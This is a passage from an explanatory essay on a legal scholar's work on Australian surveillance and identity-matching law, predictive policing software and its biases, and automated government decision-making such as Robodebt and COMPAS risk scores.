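Their objections to the identification service were more serious. A long list of agencies could authorise their own searches, for any offence, however minor. The bill did not define which images the system could take in, and the authors feared it would come to include live security camera footage and social media pictures. They recommended limiting searches without consent to the most serious crimes and national security threats, or requiring a warrant. They also cited *Digital Rights Ireland*, and suggested that indiscriminately retaining everyone's facial data could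 be equally disproportionate. This is closer to the Privacy Foundation's position than anything in the principles.

Much of the rest concerned errors by the system. A false match could lead to an arrest, and a missed match could leave someone without a job or a service. Churches and colleagues wanted accuracy tested for different groups, since studies had found that facial recognition could be less accurate for women and people of colour. They also asked for a free and simple way to appeal. Home Affairs would have access to images that other agencies controlled, so they wanted the law to specify which agency had to correct an error or answer a freedom of information request.

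*Open Secrets* argued that the government should publish its contracts and agreements with other agencies, and use open source software, here meaning software whose code anyone can inspect. Parts of the code could stay secret where security required it, but not merely because a supplier regarded them as a trade secret. The authors also preferred inspections by the Commonwealth Ombudsman to reports by the department, because the Ombudsman's inspections had already exposed unlawful access to telecommunications data.

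In October 2019 the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security declined to recommend the bill. Dreyfus (2019), in *PJCIS Report*, announced that Labor and Liberal members had jointly asked for a complete redraft. Computerworld reported that the committee wanted privacy safeguards, parliamentary oversight, annual reporting and a detailed agreement binding the participants. iTnews' *Govt told to rewrite facial recognition bills* reported that the committee also said a citizen should be able to read a law and "know what that legislation authorises".

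That sentence closely matches the principle on clarity, but the similarity does not prove influence. The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security did receive the Allens Hub paper, which it listed as submission 27. But others had made similar points, and the Law Council of Australia said in *Report on identity-matching strikes the right balance* (2019) that the committee's report reflected the Law Council's recommendations.

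The bill lapsed before the 2022 election. Parliament later passed a narrower law, the Identity Verification Services Act 2023, which allows one-to-one checks but permits searches for an unknown face only to protect people with legally assumed identities, such as undercover officers. The submission had opposed both services as drafted and raised greater concern about searches for unknown faces, which the government largely gave up.

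### Intelligence law after the research

The Law and Policy Program also addressed two wider reviews. The 2017 Independent Intelligence Review called for a framework that was "clear, coherent and contains consistent protections for Australians", and the government then commissioned a comprehensive review of intelligence law. Clarity and consistency are also among the eight principles, but the 2017 review came first and may have influenced the research as much as the reverse. INdata CRC (2018), a prospectus for a proposed research centre, used the review's recommendations on data sharing and its legal problems to argue for further work.

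The human rights lawyers' submission is better evidence that the research was used. They relied on the 2018 report throughout, and presented its proposals for an analysts' test and a common approach to proportionality to the comprehensive review. The research gave critics of the law material for their arguments, as its authors later said they hoped the principles would, though the submission does not show that the reviewers accepted those arguments.

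The comprehensive review recommended replacing Australia's scattered electronic surveillance laws with a single Act, which would have helped with the inconsistent definitions that the D2D CRC researchers had criticised. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *2024 Independent Intelligence Review* (2025) found that the government had still not implemented the recommendation and that the need for it was becoming more urgent.

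The 2024 reviewers, Heather Smith and Richard Maude, were more satisfied with oversight, judging that it was working effectively and needed only "modest additional support" to cope with larger agencies, new technology and a growing body of law. They also recommended common principles for governing artificial intelligence across the intelligence community, a framework within each agency, and training for senior staff. These recommendations overlap with those of Bennett Moses and colleagues, who had wanted agencies to understand and test their analytical tools, but nothing in either set shows that one influenced the other.

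The 2025 oversight Act brought all ten intelligence agencies under specialist oversight. It also lets the parliamentary committee review proposed counter-terrorism and national security laws, according to the Parliamentary Library. The Inspector-General and the Office of National Intelligence must brief the committee every year. The Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, an official who reviews security laws, has more freedom to choose what to investigate, according to the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security's report on the bill.

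This oversight is still uneven for a shared database such as the NCIS. The Inspector-General can examine the Criminal Intelligence Commission, which runs the system, but state bodies oversee the state detectives who search it. The official summaries of the Act mention no common proportionality test for the people who analyse the results.

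## How does the work connect to her later writing on algorithms in government?

Bennett Moses was writing about algorithms in public decisions before the D2D CRC's research began. In *Using Big Data for Legal and Law Enforcement Decisions*, Bennett Moses and Chan (2014) proposed tests for tools that use patterns in large data sets to predict outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. They named no funder, but disclosed in a footnote that both would be key researchers in the new centre.

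The article left out privacy in the collection and storage of data, which the security research later covered at length. It also left out decisions made without a person, such as automatically issued fines, a subject Bennett Moses took up in 2019 with different co-authors.

### Three tests for a new tool

The first test is *effectiveness*, meaning whether the tool leads to better decisions. Accuracy matters most for this test, and statistical tools can be very accurate. In one American comparison, a simple model correctly predicted the outcome of 75% of Supreme Court cases, against 59% for legal experts. But acting on a correlation can destroy it. If police treated tattoos as a sign of criminality, people might get fewer tattoos and commit just as many crimes.

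The second is *acceptability*, or whether the tool fits the technological frames of its users. Chan and Bennett Moses later built their interview study on this idea. The 2014 article supports the idea with past examples. New South Wales gave judges a database of past sentences to reduce disparities, but they used it much as they used precedents, to find comparable cases. Police had the most success using in-car computers to check for outstanding traffic warrants. Bennett Moses and Chan expected officers to "cherry pick" from the new tools in the same way.

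The third test is *appropriateness*, which covers legality, accountability and transparency. Virginia's parole system shows how a tool can pass the first test and fail this one. It scored prisoners on factors associated with reoffending, and sex offenders whose victims were boys served longer because they were more likely to reoffend. Suppose 40 such offenders are free and 15% reoffend, while 90 offenders against girls are free and 10% reoffend. Six boys and nine girls become victims. The policy rests on sound statistics but protects boys better than girls.

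Critics could find this flaw because Virginia's points system was public. A machine-learning system, which derives its own rules from past examples, might discriminate through a factor that correlates with race without anyone noticing. Yet publishing the factors would help offenders avoid them, so transparency can make the system less effective. Bennett Moses and Chan accepted that limited audits might sometimes have to replace publication. Bennett Moses and de Koker took a similar position on operational secrecy in *Open Secrets*.

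### How predictive policing is meant to work

In *Algorithmic prediction in policing*, Bennett Moses and Chan (2018) applied these concerns to software that forecasts crime. The article first appeared online in 2016. Both authors gave the D2D CRC as an affiliation, and the centre lists the article among its publications, though neither fact shows that the centre paid for it.

The software starts with police records of what happened, where and when. A model finds patterns in them and estimates the risk of particular crimes in each small area over the next day or shift. Commanders send patrols to the riskiest areas, hoping the police presence will deter offenders. The patrols then produce new records, which go back into the model.

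The theory behind this is reasonable. Environmental criminology, which studies how places affect crime, holds that offences cluster in "hot spots", as the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* explains. An early model tested in Los Angeles and Santa Cruz also drew on research into repeat victimisation, the tendency for one crime to be followed by others against the same target.

Bennett Moses and Chan identify four assumptions in such software:

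- *Accuracy*: the data correctly describe the crime that occurred.
- *Continuity*: the future will resemble the past. A model trained before a nightclub closes will go on sending patrols to an empty street.
- *Omitted variables*: whatever the model leaves out does not matter.
- *The importance of particular information*: some facts, above all location, matter more than others.

The first is the weakest, because police can record only what they see or what people report. In *Predictive policing*, a UNSW interview, Bennett Moses says that burglary is fairly predictable but that models do badly on domestic violence, much of which goes unreported. She adds that Australian records of offensive language make it look as if only Indigenous people swear, because police charge hardly anyone else.

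HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* describes a simulation of predictive policing for drug crime in Oakland, California. Using such records, the algorithm would have sent police back to the communities they were already over-policing, and the new arrests would then have seemed to confirm its forecast.

The fourth assumption affects what police do as well as where they go. A map of risky places points police towards patrols rather than better street lighting or help for a family in trouble, even if these would prevent more crime.

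### Why falling crime figures prove little

Suppose a police force buys the software and burglary falls by 10%. Burglary may have been falling everywhere. The force may have bought the software after an unusually bad year, in which case some fall was likely anyway. Burglars may have moved to the next suburb. Even if the patrols did reduce crime, commanders might have sent them to the same places without the software.

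Bennett Moses and Chan objected that media coverage implied success even though independent, peer-reviewed evaluations might not support it. For example, the company behind PredPol, the best-known product, claimed reductions in crime in its own study, but The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race* cites Los Angeles police statistics showing that crime fell by up to 16% over the same period in divisions without the software.

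Later research has separated two claims that vendors tend to combine: that software can predict crime, and that acting on its predictions reduces crime. Birks, Townsley and Hart (2023), in *Predictive policing in an Australian context*, tested forecasts of burglary, theft of vehicles and theft from vehicles in three parts of Queensland. Their two algorithms outperformed an approximation of current police methods, or matched it with less data. The researchers did not test whether acting on the forecasts would reduce crime, and described the evidence on that as mixed.

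The best evidence for the second claim, that the patrols reduce crime, comes from the United States. In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2021) compared areas in one jurisdiction, using near-random variation in which areas the software selected. The extra patrols reduced serious crime but had racially disproportionate effects on arrests. This finding weakens Bennett Moses's statement in the UNSW interview that nobody had demonstrated a real impact on crime. It also strengthens her concern about fairness, because the same patrols produced both the benefit and the harm.

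The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), reported with Gizmodo, analysed more than 5.9 million PredPol predictions that the reporters had found on an unsecured server. Neighbourhoods where the software suggested few patrols tended to be whiter and richer, and many went years without a prediction. That pattern does not prove the forecasts wrong, since crime may also have been lower there. Settling the question would require a measure of crime that did not depend on police records.

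Some systems score people instead of places, and their results depend heavily on what police do with the scores. From 2012, Chicago scored residents from 0 to 500 on their risk of being involved in violence. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* treats this as a secret watchlist and contrasts it with "focused deterrence", in which police warn the people at highest risk and offer them social services. Most of the two dozen evaluations in one review found that focused deterrence clearly reduced violence.

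### Who answers for a prediction?

In policing, accountability means both control over officers and a duty on them to explain what they do. Bennett Moses and Chan argue that predictive software can undermine the duty to explain. An officer who stops someone in a high-risk area can say that the software chose the area. The commander may not know why, and the company may treat the method as a trade secret. Each has only part of the explanation, so the person stopped may never get a full one.

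This gap could widen as police combine their tools. In the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), a record of a US workshop, the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh predicts that forecasts will become part of private platforms that also analyse video, number plates and social media. She expects American courts to consider a forecast as one part of the total evidence, alongside tips and an officer's own observations. A defendant might then find it hard to show how much the forecast mattered.

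Sandhu and Fussey (2020), in *The 'uberization of policing'*, found that many police officers understood the errors and biases in the data and were sceptical of the software's predictions. This fits the expectation in the 2014 article that acceptance would be uneven. The finding offers only limited reassurance about accountability, because a sceptical officer may still have to patrol where the software directs.

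### Are police still using these tools?

Several early adopters have given up predictive policing tools. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in spring 2020, after years of local resistance, and Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that June, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*. The 2014 test of acceptability focused on whether judges, lawyers and police would adopt a tool, but in Los Angeles opposition from residents also mattered.

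At a 2024 workshop, the criminologist David Weisburd said that the original applications of predictive policing had "come and gone" but that police still routinely used data to anticipate crime (National Academies, *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches*, 2024). Canadian police still use predictive tools, and Butt (2026) criticises the lack of formal government audits of the tools' effect on racial discrimination.

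Australia had little predictive policing when Bennett Moses and Chan wrote their article, so they relied mainly on American examples. Sarre and Livings (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Administration of Criminal Justice*, call the article the most common reference on the subject in Australian literature before 2020. By 2023 they had found several trials but little evidence of wholesale change in how Australian police worked.

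A trial in Queensland used an algorithm to identify people at high risk of committing further domestic violence. It assessed only known repeat offenders, and officers decided whether to intervene. Sarre and Livings call the evidence that it can reduce offending "compelling", but their main figure is that offenders already known to police for domestic violence commit 30% of the state's domestic homicides. That figure explains why police would want such a tool but doesn't show that it works. Bennett Moses discussed the trial on *Can AI prevent crime?* (2021), a podcast episode that also covered how transparency can support public trust.

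### From police software to government decisions

In 2019 Bennett Moses turned to the subject that the 2014 article had set aside. *The Rule of Law and Automation of Government Decision-Making* (Zalnieriute, Bennett Moses and Williams, 2019) examines how automating government decisions about people's rights and entitlements affects the rule of law. Bennett Moses wrote it with Monika Zalnieriute, the first author, and George Williams, a constitutional lawyer. According to Zalnieriute's *Automation in government decision making*, the article came out of a research stream on technology and the rule of law at the Allens Hub, so it belongs to a different programme from the D2D CRC's security research.

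Zalnieriute and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation. In one, people write the rules in advance, as in a program that calculates a benefit. In the other, a system derives rules from historic data, usually by machine learning. They assess both kinds by three groups of values: transparency and accountability, predictability and consistency, and equality before the law. Huggins (2021) used the same distinction in work on Australian administrative law.

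Their case studies are automated debt collection in Australia, automated welfare in Sweden, risk scores in American sentencing, and social credit in China. They conclude that automation can both strengthen and weaken the rule of law.

The Australian case, known as Robodebt, shows how a rule-based system can do both. The computer consistently applied a simple rule. To check people's fortnightly benefits, it took their annual income from tax records and averaged it across the year. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in six months, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the next six. Averaged over 26 fortnights, the income looks like $1,000 a fortnight, even in the months when the person earned nothing. The system could then raise a debt that the person did not owe. It would repeat this mistake in every similar file, whereas a careless official might make it in only a few.

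The three authors also made a submission on the scheme to a Senate inquiry in 2019. That November the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated in this way was unlawful.

Machine learning poses more problems for transparency and equality. Some American judges see a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score, with warnings, although the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret. A defendant can check a published rule against the facts of the case, but can do little to challenge a score when nobody will explain how it was calculated. The score also depends on how similar people behaved in the past, which is hard to reconcile with treating each defendant as an individual.

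Sales (2023), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, argued in *Information Law and Automated Governance* that automation can promote the rule of law by applying rules consistently and leaving a good audit trail. He also cited research in which a system used in Durham predicted reoffending more accurately than experienced police officers. Bennett Moses would probably accept much of this, since the 2019 article also describes benefits. Both arguments depend on whether a government keeps the audit trail and lets the affected person see it.

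### What carried over from the security research

Transparency and accountability appear throughout this work, from the 2014 tests to the *High Level Principles* and the article on the rule of law. The last two also include predictability. In the security principles, consistency mostly means that laws use the same terms in the same way, while in the work on automation it also means deciding like cases alike.

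Equality before the law becomes much more prominent in her later writing. In 2014 discrimination was one topic under legality, and none of the eight security principles is titled "equality". Proportionality and operational secrecy, which dominate the security work, are not among the three groups of values in the 2019 article. This probably reflects the different subjects, since a benefits agency has less reason than an intelligence agency to hide how it reaches a decision.

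Compliance by design also has a counterpart in *The Rule of Law "By Design"?*, which Zalnieriute, Bennett Moses and Williams published in the *Tulane Law Review* in 2021. The title applies to the rule of law a question that Casanovas and colleagues had faced with spent convictions. A programmer can fairly easily build in a time limit or a record of each decision, but a fair hearing is harder because the person affected may raise something the designers never considered. An intermediate work, *From Rule of Law to Statute Drafting* (2020), dealt with the legal issues that algorithms raise for government. Bennett Moses and Sarah Logan, who had also worked on the *High Level Principles*, wrote it with three others.

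When a person still makes the decision, much depends on that person's skill. In 2019 Crystal Weston, Bennett Moses and Carrie Sanders published an empirical study of the core competencies that law enforcement analysts and their supervisors need. Bennett Moses also joined a project comparing how police in different countries understand and use intelligence, funded by Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council. UNSW describes her part as concerning oversight.

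She also returned to security law. In 2021 she and Zalnieriute made a submission on counter-terrorism and the rule of law for a report to the United Nations General Assembly. In 2022 she and three colleagues responded to the Australian government's discussion paper on reforming electronic surveillance law.

### Are the values specific enough?

A critic could say that these values are too broad to settle hard cases. Almost everyone supports transparency, but people disagree about whether it requires a company to publish its code, explain one decision or admit an auditor. The values can also conflict. A fixed rule is predictable, but an official with discretion may treat someone in unusual circumstances more fairly.

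The choice of values can also change the answer. Ng (2025), in *Technology and Public Law*, assesses government automation by transparency, accountability, rationality, participation and efficiency. Only the first two match the headings of the 2019 article. A system that applied a published rule equally to everyone, but gave nobody a chance to respond before a decision, would fail Ng's test of participation. Under the 2019 headings, a critic would have to raise the same complaint under accountability.

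Bennett Moses and her co-authors have partly answered this objection. In *Automating government decision-making*, Zalnieriute, Bennett Moses and Williams (2021) concede that the rule of law is an "elusive concept", but say they use it because people worldwide accept it as a guide to how governments should behave. Bennett Moses and Chan made a similar concession in 2014 when they called their account of the legal norms "crude statements". They thought a high level of generality was enough for a preliminary look at tools that were not yet fully developed.

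That defence was reasonable in 2014 but has become weaker as governments have started using the tools. Countries around the world may also agree on the rule of law partly because each can interpret the phrase in its own way. Robodebt suggests a more modest role for the values. They help identify what is wrong with a system, but the government lost on the narrower ground that an averaged income was not enough to establish that a particular person owed a debt.
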